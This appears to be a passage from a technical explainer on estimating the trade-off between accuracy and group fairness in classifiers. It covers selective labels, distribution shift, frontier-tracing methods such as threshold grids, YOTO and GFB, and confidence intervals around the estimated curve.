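The size of the trade-off also depends on the measures used. The dropout programme considered about 300,000 students a year, of whom roughly 75,000 would drop out, so its 10,000 places could reach at most 13% of them. If it reached 10% of such students in one group and 3% in another, the first rate would be more than three times the second, but the EOP violation, measured as a difference, would be only 0.07. Similarly, if precision fell by one percentage point, the programme would miss 100 more students who needed help, but accuracy over all 300,000 would fall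 by less than 0.07 percentage points. These results give good reason to expect small trade-offs in programmes that offer few places, but much less reason to expect them for a lender that approves half its applicants.

A jail booking depends on what the police do as well as on what a person does, so having equal true positive rates for bookings does not guarantee that the programme reaches people in need equally well across groups.

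### Objections to drawing the curve at all

Cooper and Abrams argue that faulty labels are only part of the problem. Their example is redlining, in which US lenders denied loans to qualified Black applicants and marked them as likely defaulters. A model trained on such records will keep rejecting people who would repay. Equal opportunity offers limited protection, because the same records determine who counts as qualified. They object to judging a decision's accuracy and fairness without considering its history.

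They also argue that treating fairness and accuracy as quantities to trade is a choice that sets the two in opposition and hides the possibility that the accurate decision is also the fair one. They object to the phrase "cost of fairness" because it implies that fairness is what needs justifying, when one could just as reasonably speak of the cost of accuracy.

The objection about labels is right, as the employer's two columns show. The objection that accuracy and fairness are assumed to be opposed applies to some of the literature but not to the frontier itself, whose definition leaves open whether a trade-off exists. If the most accurate rule is fair, the curve stays at zero up to the highest achievable accuracy, as it does for the employer on actual performance. The curve can also be read in either direction. On the ratings, the employer could say that fairness lowers accuracy by 5 points,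 or that the last 5 points of accuracy require a hiring gap of 50 points. Under the second reading, the employer has to justify seeking the extra accuracy.

Cooper and Abrams also question whether collecting more data on marginalised people is a reasonable remedy. Dutta and colleagues agree that it would be unfair if it meant surveillance without consent. But they point out that people who apply for a job or seek medical care often want to be assessed more closely, and that an institution can collect the extra information from every group. This answers the concern about singling people out better than the concern that history has biased the labels. If the labels are wrong, more features will only help the classifier predict those wrong labels more closely.

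### Outcomes that nobody observes

A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so even error-free records lack the outcomes of everyone it turned down. Economists and computer scientists call this the *selective labels* problem.

Suppose a bank had 1,000 applicants. It lent to 600, of whom 480 repaid, and declined the other 400. The bank's accuracy was 0.88 if none of those 400 would have repaid, and 0.48 if all of them would have. The bank can calculate an accuracy of 0.80 from its loans alone, but that figure covers only the 600 people it lent to.

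Some rules can still be compared. Suppose that 100 of the borrowers, 60 in group a and 40 in group b, had recently missed a payment elsewhere, and that only 30% of them repaid in each group. A rule that also declines these 100 makes 40 more correct decisions. Its accuracy is between 0.52 and 0.92, which overlaps almost completely with the old rule's range. But it is 4 percentage points more accurate than the old rule whatever the missing outcomes are, because both rules decline the 400 applicants whose outcomes are missing. If the bank originally lent to 360 people in group a and 240 in group b, the new rule also narrows the DP gap from 0.24 to 0.20, and the bank can calculate that gap without knowing who would repay.

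Liu and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general test for rules that do not use group membership, with DP as the fairness measure. To test whether an existing rule could be on the frontier, they assume its decision was right wherever the outcome is missing. This is the hardest case for any alternative, because changing any of those decisions can only lose accuracy. If an alternative still lowers both groups' error rates without widening the DP gap, it does so whatever the missing outcomes are. If the existing rule cannot be on the frontier, their method finds the alternative of this kind with the largest improvement it can guarantee to both groups.

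Liu and colleagues also bound the frontier itself. Each way of filling in the missing outcomes gives a different frontier, and they characterise the region that these frontiers cover together. The true frontier is somewhere inside this region. However, two points in the region may rely on contradictory assumptions about the same people's outcomes, so a curve drawn through it may not be the frontier under any single set of outcomes.

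These results require every type of applicant, as described by the recorded features, to include some borrowers who repaid and some who defaulted. They therefore do not apply to a bank that has never lent below a certain credit score, which is a common case. They also do not cover EOP, where missing outcomes would make the gap uncertain as well as the accuracy. Liu and colleagues are still working on empirical applications, so it is unclear how wide the region would be for a real lender.

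A lender can estimate a single frontier if it accepts two stronger assumptions. Among applicants with the same recorded features, the decision to lend must be unrelated to group membership and to whether the person would repay, and every applicant must have had some chance of a loan. The lender can then weight each borrower by the inverse of that chance, so someone with a one in four chance of approval stands in for four applicants. Liu and colleagues warn that "soft information", such as an impression from an interview, can violate the first assumption. Approving some applicants at random ensures that it holds for them.

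### Another place or another year

Even with perfect labels, a curve describes only the population they came from. Wick and colleagues point out that the COMPAS data, for example, cover only people who had reached a particular stage of the legal process in one Florida county in 2013 and 2014, under its pattern of policing at the time. The label records only reoffending that was detected within two years.

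If group 0's finances improve and everyone's score in that group rises by 0.1, the lender in Dataset A is no longer on the frontier, even though its rule has not changed. Last year, thresholds of 0.60 for group 1 and 0.40 for group 0 approved half of each group and put the lender on the frontier, at an accuracy of 0.700. This year, the same thresholds approve 62.5% of group 0 and 50% of group 1, which gives a DP gap of 0.125 in group 0's favor and an accuracy of 0.694. The frontier has also moved, and parity is now possible at an accuracy of 0.703. The lender's suboptimality gap has risen from zero to 0.125, but last year's curve does not show this.

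In that example the lender still knows everyone's score. If the link between features and repayment changes, for instance in a recession, the model's scores become wrong too. Similar problems can arise when a hospital uses a medical-imaging model developed at another hospital.

A training sample can also be unrepresentative of the population. In a second experiment, Wick and colleagues made positive labels artificially rare for one group in the training data only. Two methods that enforced parity on this sample overcorrected and favoured that group when applied to the population. A third enforced parity on unlabelled data from the population and kept the groups' selection rates almost equal. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), one reviewer called this method's assumption that the unlabelled data are fair a critical limitation, and added that it is not obvious how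 to collect such data.

Decisions can also change the next set of records. A lender that turns down more of one group this year will have fewer good borrowers from that group in next year's data. Sharma and Deshpande modelled this recurring bias and derived a limit on the number of rounds after which an EOP constraint can still recover the original best rule.

A developer can check how much a year matters by testing thresholds on later cases, as Rodolfa and colleagues did. In the jail data, thresholds from earlier cases kept the true positive rates of Black and white people close to equal in successive periods. The results for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of each cohort, varied much more.

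## Tracing the curve with trained models

Developers who have settled on labels and a population still don't know anyone's true score, so they cannot apply the formulas for the optimal curve directly. Most of them instead train models, measure each one's accuracy and fairness violation on held-out records, and keep the models that no other model beats on both. When measured on the whole population, the true frontier lies on or below a curve through these models. The procedures differ mainly in how many models they train and which parts of the frontier they miss.

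### Moving the thresholds of one model

The procedure that requires the least computation is to train one model. The developer uses it to score a held-out set of records, applies every combination of group thresholds on a grid, computes the accuracy and the gap for each combination, and discards any combination that another beats. With 100 thresholds per group, there are 10,000 combinations for two groups and a million for three, but checking each one only requires counting.

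Wilms and Heitz beat Liu and Vicente's gradient-based algorithm on the Adult data with thresholds from a 100 by 100 grid. They fitted a logistic regression to 5,000 people and tried every pair of thresholds on another 40,222. They left out ceilings, which would have quadrupled the number of rules and cannot help under demographic parity.

They chose the best threshold pairs on the same people they used to measure them, so chance makes their curve look somewhat better than it should. The effect is small here, since the standard error of an accuracy near 0.85 is about 0.2 percentage points with 40,222 records. With 1,000 records it would be 1.1 points, nearly as much as the accuracy lost under full parity in Dataset A. A developer with so few records should choose the thresholds on one set and measure them on another.

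For DP and EOP, developers can skip the grid, because the threshold formulas leave only one number, λ, to search for. Sakata and Fukuchi timed this shortcut, under the name FairBayes, on CelebA, a collection of 202,599 face photographs, and it found new thresholds in about 0.05 seconds. However, the shortcut assumes that the model's scores are correct probabilities. If a model exaggerates one group's scores, the formula puts that group's threshold in the wrong place, whereas a fine enough grid still includes the right one.

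Other ways of adjusting a trained model are slower. One that Taufiq and colleagues tested took about 10 minutes per setting, so 40 settings took four times as long as training the original model.

Group thresholds can be used only in rules that take group membership into account, and they cannot make up for scores that fail to identify borderline cases. Sakata and Fukuchi also cite a proof by Woodworth and colleagues that adjusting a trained model cannot always achieve the best accuracy possible under EO.

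### One model for each penalty weight

The alternative is to build the fairness goal into training. The usual method minimises

prediction loss + λ · smooth violation

where the prediction loss is typically *cross-entropy*, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily. The developer picks a list of values for λ, trains a new model for each, and measures them all. Low values give accurate models with wide gaps, and high values the reverse. Taufiq and colleagues trained 40 networks per experiment, at about 100 minutes each, which comes to 67 hours for one curve.

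The measure of fairness violation has to be smooth because training improves a network through tiny changes to its parameters. A tiny change usually flips no decisions, so the true gap in approval rates doesn't change and its gradient is zero. A common substitute uses each group's average predicted probability instead of its approval rate.

This stand-in can understate or overstate the DP gap. Suppose everyone in group 1 has a predicted probability of 0.6, while in group 0 half the people have 0.9 and half have 0.3. Both averages are 0.6, so the stand-in is zero, but a threshold of 1/2 approves all of group 1 and half of group 0, a DP gap of 0.5. If instead everyone in group 0 has 0.6 and everyone in group 1 has 0.8, the same threshold approves everybody and there is no gap, but the stand-in is 0.2, and training will distort the scores to reduce it.

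A steeper stand-in approximates the true gap more closely. It converts each probability p to its *logit*, log(p/(1 − p)), multiplies this by a constant such as 10, and converts the result back to a number between 0 and 1. In the first example, the stand-in is then 0.48, close to the true gap of 0.5. But the steeper function is almost flat far from the threshold, so only people near it have much influence on training. When Taufiq and colleagues trained models with one stand-in, 14% were measurably less fair than they needed to be, compared with 33% for another stand-in.

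### Points that no penalty weight can find

A weighted sum can miss part of the frontier even when it uses the exact fairness gap instead of a proxy. Suppose a class contains only three models, P, Q and R.

| Model | Error | Gap | Error + 0.1 × gap | Error + 0.25 × gap | Error + 0.5 × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.220 | 0.250 | 0.300 |
| Q | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.252 | 0.270 | 0.300 |
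| R | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

All three are on the frontier, since none of them beats another on both measures. But P has the lowest sum when λ is below 0.25 and R has the lowest when it is above, so Q never has the lowest sum. A lender who needs an accuracy of at least 0.76 would end up with P and a gap of 0.20, although Q would have met the requirement with a gap of 0.12.

Minimising a weighted sum is like sliding a straight line towards the frontier until it touches. The line touches P and R but passes below Q, which sits in a dent. If the lender may choose between P and R at random, the problem disappears, because following R four times out of five and P otherwise gives an accuracy of 0.76 with a gap of at most 0.04. Sharma and colleagues prove that every point on the Bayes-optimal frontier, which has no dents, minimises the weighted sum for some λ, but this is not guaranteed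 for ordinary networks.

Straight stretches of the curve cause a milder version of the same problem. In Dataset B, the exact penalty produces the widest gap when λ is below 0.4 and parity when it is above, so a developer could train 40 models and get only two distinct points.

One remedy is to minimise the larger of two weighted terms instead of their sum. With a weight of 1 on the error and 2 on the gap, the larger term is 0.40 for P, 0.24 for Q and 0.25 for R, so Q is chosen. In *Learning Pareto manifolds in high dimensions*, Wegel, Kovačević and colleagues (2025) point out that both approaches recover frontier points only under certain conditions.

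Wegel and colleagues also prove that a standard method for coping with scarce data can fail for compromises between two goals. When a problem has many features but only a few matter, developers often add a penalty that favours models with few active features. In regression problems with two goals, this works for each goal alone but not in general for a compromise between them, because the best compromise may use many features even when the best model for each goal uses few. They instead estimate the underlying quantities first and compute the whole frontier from those, much as the threshold method does with scores.

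### Setting a limit instead of a penalty

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal et al., 2018) sets a limit on the true gap and reduces the problem to a series of ordinary classification problems. Each round starts with a penalty λ on the gap, which determines the weight of each training record. In Dataset A with λ = 0.1, records in group 1 have weight 0.8 for people who repaid and 1.2 for people who defaulted, and these weights are swapped in group 0. Any learning algorithm that accepts weighted records can then fit a model. With these weights, approving someone in group 1 gives a lower expected weighted error than rejecting them when 0.8η exceeds 1.2(1 − η), which happens when η is above 0.6, the threshold for parity.

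After each round the algorithm measures the gap, raises the penalty on it if it exceeds the limit or lowers the penalty if it is below the limit, and fits another model. The final rule chooses at random among the models from all the rounds. Because the class then includes such mixtures, its frontier never curves inward, and setting the limit can select any point on a straight segment.

The method works only as well as the algorithm that fits the weighted records, and that algorithm nearly always uses a smooth loss of its own. Applicants may also object to the lottery. Each new limit requires a new run. In the experiments by Taufiq and colleagues, 40 runs of about 90 minutes each took 60 hours.

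### One network for every weight

You Only Train Once (YOTO), which Alexey Dosovitskiy and Josip Djolonga introduced in 2020, removes the need to retrain the network for each λ. Taufiq and colleagues adapted it to fairness. The network receives λ as an input alongside the person's features. Each training step draws a random λ and computes the penalised loss with it, so the network learns to adjust its predictions to λ. After training, the developer can enter any λ and get the corresponding classifier.

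The value of λ enters through *FiLM* layers, short for feature-wise linear modulation. A small side network converts λ into a scale γ and a shift β for each of the main network's intermediate features u, which becomes

γ(λ) · u + β(λ)

Changing λ thus strengthens some features and weakens others, without altering the main network's own parameters.

Training YOTO took about 105 minutes, compared with about 4,000 for the 40 separate networks. Taufiq and colleagues found that YOTO's curves generally agreed with the separate networks' results and were smoother. The separate networks' results scattered widely at high accuracy on Jigsaw, a dataset of online comments. But in 2 of the 12 combinations of dataset and fairness measure, DP and EO on Adult, the separate networks did better than YOTO, so a smooth curve can still be higher than the optimal one.

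YOTO has the same faults as the penalty it minimises, including misleading stand-ins for the fairness measure and missed dents in the curve, as well as some of its own. Its supporting theorem assumes a network large enough to match the best separate network at every λ. According to Sakata and Fukuchi, the original experiments showed that the network typically has to be about twice as wide, with roughly four times as many connections between layers.

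The distribution of λ matters too. In their YOTO runs, Sakata and Fukuchi drew λ from 0.000001 to 10, with each factor of ten equally likely, so about 70% of the draws were below 0.1. If the penalty matters only above that value, the network spends most of its training on nearly identical problems, and the fair end of the curve is estimated less well.

### Features that suit later threshold changes

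Sakata and Fukuchi keep the threshold method but change the model underneath. Their method, Guidance to Fairest-Boundary (GFB), trains a network whose scores cluster near the fairest rule's thresholds, the pattern that their theorem links to an efficient trade-off. The lower part of the network turns the original features into new ones, and the upper part turns those into a score. Training repeats these steps:

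1. Find the thresholds that would give parity with the current scores.
2. For each person whose score lies between the ordinary threshold and their group's parity threshold, add a penalty that grows with the distance from the parity threshold.
3. Add the ordinary prediction loss, and adjust the lower part to reduce the total.
4. Adjust the upper part to predict the label as well as possible from the new features.

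Once training ends, the developer moves the thresholds in the usual way.

The theorem does not show that this should lower the curve. New features computed from the old ones contain no extra information, so no rule based on them can beat the best rule based on the originals. Clustering could even make the curve steeper near parity just by making the fairest rule less accurate. Any real improvement has to come from the network getting closer to the same frontier.

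In tests, GFB improved on thresholds alone. Sakata and Fukuchi ran five methods on two image datasets, CelebA and UTKFace, and two tabular ones, Adult and COMPAS, with DP as the criterion. Each method produced ten points, which the researchers summarised by *hypervolume*, the area between the points and a reference point with low accuracy and a wide gap. A larger hypervolume is better. The table gives averages over five runs. EPO and FairBiNN train a separate network for each setting, so the last column multiplies their training time by ten.

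| Method | CelebA | UTKFace | Adult | COMPAS | Training for ten points on CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | 0.773 | 0.846 | 0.724 | 0.819 | 12.7 hours |
| FairBiNN | 0.692 | 0.888 | 0.755 | 0.841 | 6.2 hours |
| YOTO | 0.607 | 0.748 | 0.649 | 0.644 | 0.5 hours |
| Thresholds alone (FairBayes) | 0.726 | 0.820 | 0.785 | 0.760 | 0.5 hours |
| GFB | 0.820 | 0.858 | 0.801 | 0.816 | 0.8 hours |

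GFB beat thresholds alone on all four datasets, but took 1.2 to 1.7 times the training time. The gain on CelebA is solid. On Adult it is only 0.016, and the average gain is smaller than the first quartile of the five runs, so at least one run must have gone badly. FairBiNN did better than GFB on UTKFace and COMPAS but produced more poor points. Hypervolume is a crude measure because one good extreme point can raise it a lot, and it doesn't show how wide the gap is at the accuracy a lender needs.

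YOTO came last on every dataset, which is hard to reconcile with the results of Taufiq and colleagues. Differences in set-up may explain part of this. Sakata and Fukuchi do not mention widening the YOTO networks. They also chose the final versions of GFB and FairBayes by hypervolume on validation data but chose YOTO's by its loss, which put YOTO at a disadvantage on the measure they reported. Each team also had its own method to promote. A developer who uses YOTO should train a few separate networks as a check.

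### Estimating the limit without a fair model

All the curves so far depend on how well someone trained a model. Sharma and colleagues estimate the Bayes-optimal frontier directly, for group-aware rules under DP or EOP. Their method uses each person's group and a *soft label* c, which is the person's score η or an estimate of it.

They split the records into two sets. The first gives the group sizes and base rates, which the formulas turn into thresholds for any λ. The second gives the approval rates or true positive rates at those thresholds, and the error:

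estimated error = average of c + average of (1 − 2c) over everyone, counting only people above their threshold

This is the accuracy formula behind the thresholds, rewritten in terms of error. At λ = 0, the result is the lowest possible error, the average of min(c, 1 − c).

To trace the curve, the algorithm repeatedly halves the range of λ. In Dataset A with DP, the range runs from 0 to 0.5. The midpoint, 0.25, overshoots and puts group 0 ahead by 0.375, so the next try is 0.125, which still leaves group 0 ahead by 0.063. At 0.0625 group 1 is ahead by 0.094, and at 0.09375 by only 0.016. Each try adds a point, and the points bunch up near parity. (The printed algorithm updates the wrong end of the range. In this example it would go from 0.25 to 0.375, further from parity.)

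Sharma and colleagues prove that with exact soft labels the estimates converge to the true values at any fixed λ. Their bound is loose, requiring about 860,000 records in the second set alone to ensure with 95% confidence that the estimated error is within one percentage point of the true error, although far fewer would usually be enough. The guarantee also does not yet cover the whole curve, because the halving procedure chooses each λ using the data.

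They tested the method on three kinds of soft labels, averaging over five runs:

- Simulated data with 100 features that follow bell curves, where they could calculate every soft label exactly.
- CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs that about 50 people each had labelled. The soft label is the share of people who chose a category. Since the photographs have no social groups, the researchers used one division of the categories, such as animals and artefacts, as the label and another as the group.
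- The Adult data, with the predictions of a logistic regression as soft labels.

On all three datasets, the estimated curve lay below those of three methods that produce classifiers, including the one by Agarwal and colleagues, and varied least between runs. Several of the rival curves were also some way from the estimated limit where no fairness requirement applied. Sharma and colleagues suggest that those methods may be overfitting. The comparison is convincing on the simulated data because the soft labels are exact, but it is weaker on Adult, where the limit is only as good as the logistic regression.

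### When soft labels are too confident

The estimate does not check soft labels against actual outcomes. If a model assigns a repayment probability of 0.9 to a group in which only 70% repay, the formula gives an error of 10% when the true error is 30%.

In one example, two groups are the same size and everyone's true score is either 0.3 or 0.7. As in Dataset B, 62.5% of group 1 and 37.5% of group 0 have the higher score. A model ranks everyone correctly but reports the scores as 0.1 and 0.9.

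| | True limit | Limit estimated from overconfident scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Highest accuracy with no DP gap | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy lost at parity | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The limit looks 15 to 20 points better than it is, so a lender already at the true optimum would appear to have a poor model. Parity also seems to reduce accuracy by twice as much as it does. Checking the average score would not expose the problem, because it is 0.5 in both cases, the same as the share who repay. The lender would have to check within each group whether about 90% of the people with a score of 0.9 repay.

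CIFAR-10H has a subtler version of this bias. If people are evenly divided about a photograph, the best possible error is 0.5, but 50 votes rarely split exactly 25 to 25. The smaller side averages about 44% of the votes, so the estimated error is too low. The vote shares also come in steps of about 0.02, whereas the theory assumes that no single score between 0 and 1 accounts for a noticeable fraction of cases.

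A model can also make the limit look worse than it is. If its scores match the observed frequencies but don't capture useful patterns in the features, the estimate is for the best rule based on those scores, and a better model could beat it. A curve from a logistic regression may therefore make the limit look better or worse than it is. Sharma and colleagues leave noisy soft labels to future work.

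### Limits that no rule may reach

Two other methods are also meant to find a limit that does not depend on a trained fair model. In 2020 Joon Sik Kim, Jiahao Chen and Ameet Talwalkar proposed the *fairness-confusion tensor*, a table of correct approvals, wrong approvals, correct refusals and wrong refusals for each group. With two groups, its eight entries contain the same information as the eight numbers that Wang and colleagues optimised, and a computer can search for the best table in the same way.

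In the basic version, the table only has to match the group sizes and base rates, without the conditions that Wang and colleagues added. This version therefore gives datasets A and B the same frontier as the lender with perfect foresight, with no trade-off under EOP or EO.

This helps explain why none of the methods that Taufiq and colleagues tried on Adult reached the published frontier. About a third of the people in Adult are women, and the base rates for women and men differ by 0.197, so a bound based only on group sizes and base rates would allow an accuracy of about 0.93 with no DP gap. Ordinary models reach about 0.85 even with no fairness requirement, so a bound this loose would be out of reach however well anyone trained their models.

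The other method is MIFPO (Model-Independent Fairness-Performance Optimization), by Mark Kozdoba, Binyamin Perets and Shie Mannor. It takes scores from a calibrated classifier and computes a DP frontier by discrete optimisation. When Sharma and colleagues gave it the same soft labels as their own method, its curve was lower in almost every case and varied much more between runs. They argue that MIFPO optimises a proxy that lies below nearly any curve obtainable from the data, so a classifier's distance from it is not very informative. They are a rival team, but their explanation is plausible because their own estimate converges to the true frontier when the soft labels are exact, and a curve that stayed well below it would be too optimistic. On Adult, where the soft labels are estimates, either curve could be wrong.

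### Which procedure estimates which curve

The last column describes the population curve, before any error from measuring it on a limited sample.

| Procedure | Curve it estimates | Where the result tends to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold grid on one model | Best group-aware threshold rules based on that model's scores | On or above the Bayes-optimal frontier, and far above if the scores are poor |
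| One model per penalty weight | Frontier of the model class, except for dents | On or above the class frontier |
| Reductions | Frontier of lotteries over the model class | On or above that frontier, which may be lower than the one without lotteries |
| YOTO | The same curve as one model per penalty weight | On or above the frontier of its own network class, and higher if the network is too small |
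| GFB | Best group-aware threshold rules based on the learned features | On or above the Bayes-optimal frontier |
| Soft labels | Bayes-optimal frontier for group-aware rules, under DP or EOP | Too low if the soft labels are overconfident, too high if they miss useful patterns |
| Fairness-confusion tensor, basic version | Limit set by group sizes and base rates alone | On or below the Bayes-optimal frontier, often far below |
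| MIFPO | A proxy for the Bayes-optimal frontier, under DP only | Below the soft-label estimate in almost every test |

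## Putting confidence intervals around an estimated curve

The two COMPAS curves in the first section came from the same YOTO network, although one looked clearly worse. Taufiq and colleagues measured the network on two random halves of their *calibration data*, a set of 2,000 held-out records. Sampling error alone can explain the difference between the curves. In a sample of 1,000 people, half from each group, the measured DP gap has a standard error of about 0.03, so two measurements of the same network often differ by 0.04 or more.

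Taufiq and colleagues also plotted a third curve, from a network that is actually worse because they stopped its training after 20 passes through the data instead of letting it run for up to 1,000. To distinguish the effects of chance from those of poor training, they put a 95% confidence interval around the optimal curve. They computed this range from the calibration data, using a method that captures the true value in at least 95% of samples.

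### An upper limit from any model

The upper end of the interval takes one trained model h and a few lines of reasoning.

1. Compute a lower limit L on the model's true accuracy, by a method that is wrong in at most 2.5% of samples.
2. Compute an upper limit U on its true fairness violation, again wrong in at most 2.5% of samples.
3. At least one of the two is wrong in at most 5% of samples, because the chance that either of two things happens is never more than the sum of their chances (the *union bound*).
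4. When both are right, h has an accuracy of at least L, so it is one of the models over which τ*(L) takes the minimum. That minimum cannot exceed h's own violation, which is at most U. So τ*(L) ≤ U.
5. Since τ* never falls as the required accuracy rises, U is also an upper limit at every accuracy below L.

None of these steps requires h to be a good model. The COMPAS network that stopped training early would also give a valid upper limit, but it would be higher and less useful.

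Suppose a bank has 1,000 calibration cases, 200 of them in the smaller group, and its model has a measured accuracy of 0.80 and a measured DP gap of 0.10. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin for the accuracy of

√(ln 40 / (2 × 1,000)) = 0.043

where 40 is 1/0.025. For the gap, Taufiq and colleagues suggest drawing 200 people at random from the larger group and pairing each with someone from the smaller one. The difference between the two decisions in a pair is −1, 0 or 1, and the average difference estimates the signed gap. These values span a range of 2, which doubles the margin:

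2 × √(ln 80 / (2 × 200)) = 0.209

The 40 has become 80 because the signed gap could be off in either direction. The bank can therefore say with 95% confidence only that τ*(0.757) ≤ 0.309. The bank learns little from this bound, because the most accurate rule in the first section's lending example had a gap of only 0.28 without any attempt to reduce it. With 20,000 cases, 4,000 of them in the smaller group, the margins shrink to 0.010 and 0.047, and the bound becomes τ*(0.790) ≤ 0.147.

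Estimating the EOP gap takes even more data, because it uses only people with positive labels. If 80 of the 200 people in the smaller group would repay, the margin for the EOP gap is 0.33.

### Getting more out of the same records

Here, pairing ignores 600 of the 800 people in the larger group. Taufiq and colleagues also describe computing a separate interval for each group's approval rate and adding the margins. They expected this to give wider intervals than pairing, and it does with 500 people in each group (0.142 against 0.132). With groups of 200 and 800, it gives narrower intervals than pairing (0.169 against 0.209).

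A third way beats both. Hoeffding's inequality also applies directly to the difference between two averages of different sizes:

√((ln 80 / 2) × (1/200 + 1/800)) = 0.117

This brings the bank's statement down to τ*(0.757) ≤ 0.217 without a single extra record.

Replacing Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the most variable data possible, can also narrow the interval. *Bernstein's inequality* takes the variance into account. An *asymptotic* interval treats the average as following a bell curve, which is nearly true in large samples. The table applies all three to the paired data, assuming the model approves 50% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one.

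| Method | Accuracy margin | Gap margin | Upper limit, 1,000 cases | Upper limit, 20,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.043 | 0.209 | τ*(0.757) ≤ 0.309 | τ*(0.790) ≤ 0.147 |
| Bernstein | 0.036 | 0.162 | τ*(0.764) ≤ 0.262 | τ*(0.792) ≤ 0.134 |
| Asymptotic | 0.025 | 0.111 | τ*(0.775) ≤ 0.211 | τ*(0.794) ≤ 0.125 |

Only the Hoeffding row holds exactly at every sample size with no further information. Bernstein's inequality is just as strict if the bank knows the variance, but in practice it has to estimate that too. (The formula that Taufiq and colleagues print works only if σ² is the variance of the whole sum. Their text defines it as the variance of a single term, which would give an accuracy margin of 0.003 instead of 0.036.)

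The *bootstrap* is a fourth option. The bank draws many new samples of the same size from its calibration data, with replacement, and measures how much the result varies across them. In large samples the resulting interval is close to the asymptotic one, but the method can fail badly in small groups. If the model approved none of 30 people, every new sample will also contain no approvals, and the interval for that group's approval rate will have zero width, although the true rate could easily be 5%.

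Taufiq and colleagues set aside 10% of each dataset for calibration, which for COMPAS is only about 620 people. They judged the Bernstein, bootstrap and asymptotic intervals informative with as few as 500 cases for COMPAS and 1,000 for the other datasets.

Taufiq and colleagues define the equalized odds violation as the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates, rather than the larger of the two. But their pairing recipe produces an interval for the absolute value of the gaps' signed sum, so a gap of 0.1 favouring one group would cancel a gap of 0.1 favouring the other. A developer should instead compute an interval for each gap and then combine them.

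### Why the lower limit needs a guess

A bank might also want to show that no model could do much better than its own. The calculation starts the same way, with an upper limit U′ on the model's accuracy and a lower limit L′ on its violation. If both are right, then

τ*(U′) ≥ τ*(acc(h)) = Φ(h) − Δ(h) ≥ L′ − Δ(h)

where Δ(h) is the model's suboptimality gap. With 20,000 calibration cases, the bank gets τ*(0.810) ≥ 0.053 − Δ(h). With 1,000, L′ is zero and the bank learns nothing.

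The bank can't learn Δ(h) from calibration data, however much it collects, because the data only measure the performance of models it has already trained. The crude model for Dataset A, for example, reports only whether each applicant's score is above or below 1/2. Using it to halve the DP gap gives an accuracy of 0.681 and a gap of 0.125. With unlimited calibration data, the bank would know both numbers exactly. But if it assumed that Δ(h) was zero, it would wrongly conclude that 0.125 was the smallest gap possible at that accuracy, because a better model could achieve the same accuracy with no gap.

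*When Are Trade-Off Functions Testable from Finite Samples?* (2026) has the same asymmetry for a trade-off unrelated to fairness, between the two kinds of error in a statistical test. Its upper band holds for any pair of distributions if the collection of candidate tests is not too flexible, but its lower band also requires that collection to contain the best tests.

Taufiq and colleagues estimate Δ(h) by training a few extra networks in the ordinary way, each with its own randomly chosen penalty weight λ. On the calibration data, they look for networks with a smaller violation than the YOTO network at the same or higher accuracy. They set Δ(h) to the largest difference in violation and subtract it from the lower limit along the whole curve. In the bank's case, an extra network with an accuracy of 0.805 and a gap of 0.07 would give a Δ(h) of 0.03 and reduce the lower limit from 0.053 to 0.023.

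Before this adjustment, 54% of the points from separately trained networks lay below the lower limit for equalized odds on the Adult data. Using two extra networks reduced this share to zero. For demographic parity on Adult, the share fell from 25% to zero. Using five extra networks instead of two made no difference for either criterion. The adjustment did not affect the other ten combinations of dataset and criterion.

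This check is sensible, but it can only show that Δ(h) is at least some amount, and even that is subject to sampling error. If YOTO and the extra networks share a weakness, such as a misleading stand-in for the fairness gap, all of them will miss the frontier by a similar distance and the estimate of Δ(h) will be too small. The lower limit therefore depends on a guess about Δ(h), whereas the upper limit has a 95% guarantee.

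### What more training data would do

Taufiq and colleagues also prove that Δ(h) shrinks as the *training* set grows. Suppose h has the smallest violation on the training data among all models that reach a required accuracy there. Then, with high probability, Δ(h) is at most of order n^(−γ), ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training records and γ is at most 1/2. Many common model classes have γ = 1/2, so halving the bound for them takes about four times as much training data.

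The theorem is less reassuring for networks trained in practice because it assumes that training finds the exact best model on the training data. YOTO and competing methods instead minimise a smooth surrogate loss by gradient descent, and may stop at a different model. The bound also contains unknown constants, so developers cannot use it to quantify Δ(h).

The theorem also assumes that the slope of the frontier is bounded. The frontier for Dataset A becomes infinitely steep as the required accuracy approaches the highest possible, so the theorem does not apply near that end, where a tiny shortfall in accuracy corresponds to a much larger excess in the gap.

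In a simulation where they could compute the true curve, Taufiq and colleagues did see Δ(h) fall as they added training data. They gave each person one feature, centred on 0 in one group and 1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.2. They labelled people above 0.5 as 1 and the rest as 0, then flipped a random 10% of the labels. They trained on 5,000 cases, calibrated on 2,000, and found the true curve by trying a fine grid of cut-offs on 500,000. All four kinds of interval contained the true curve.

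That result is encouraging, but the test was not demanding. With one feature, a logistic regression can represent every cut-off exactly, so Δ(h) was likely to be small. Checking a 95% guarantee would also require repeating the whole exercise hundreds of times and counting how often it fails.

### An odd row in the COMPAS results

For equalized odds on COMPAS with bootstrap intervals, the appendix table puts 80% of the separately trained networks' points below the lower limit, 17% inside the band and 3% above it, which looks alarming. These figures are the same with zero, two or five extra networks. The accompanying text, however, describes this as a case where YOTO did better than most of its rivals, so the extra networks would not be expected to move the limit.

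The table and the text can't both be right. If four in five separate networks beat the lower limit, five picked at random would all fail to beat it only about 1 time in 3,000.

A second table, for the same dataset and criterion but with Bernstein intervals, puts 10% of the separate points below the band, 87% inside and 3% above. A bootstrap band is usually narrower, so it should have somewhat more than 10% of the points below it and somewhat less than 87% inside. Swapping the two suspicious bootstrap entries gives 17% below and 80% inside, which matches that expectation. The entries were most likely swapped by mistake, though nothing in the paper confirms this.

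Even 17% would be more than a reliable lower limit should allow, and the share was also too high in other cases. With Bernstein intervals and two extra networks, between 13% and 15% of the points from one penalty method fell below the limit for DP on Adult and for EOP on both CelebA and Jigsaw. Some of those points may have fallen below it by chance, since they are also estimated from a finite sample. For others, Δ(h) was probably larger than the estimate from the extra networks.

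### One point or the whole curve

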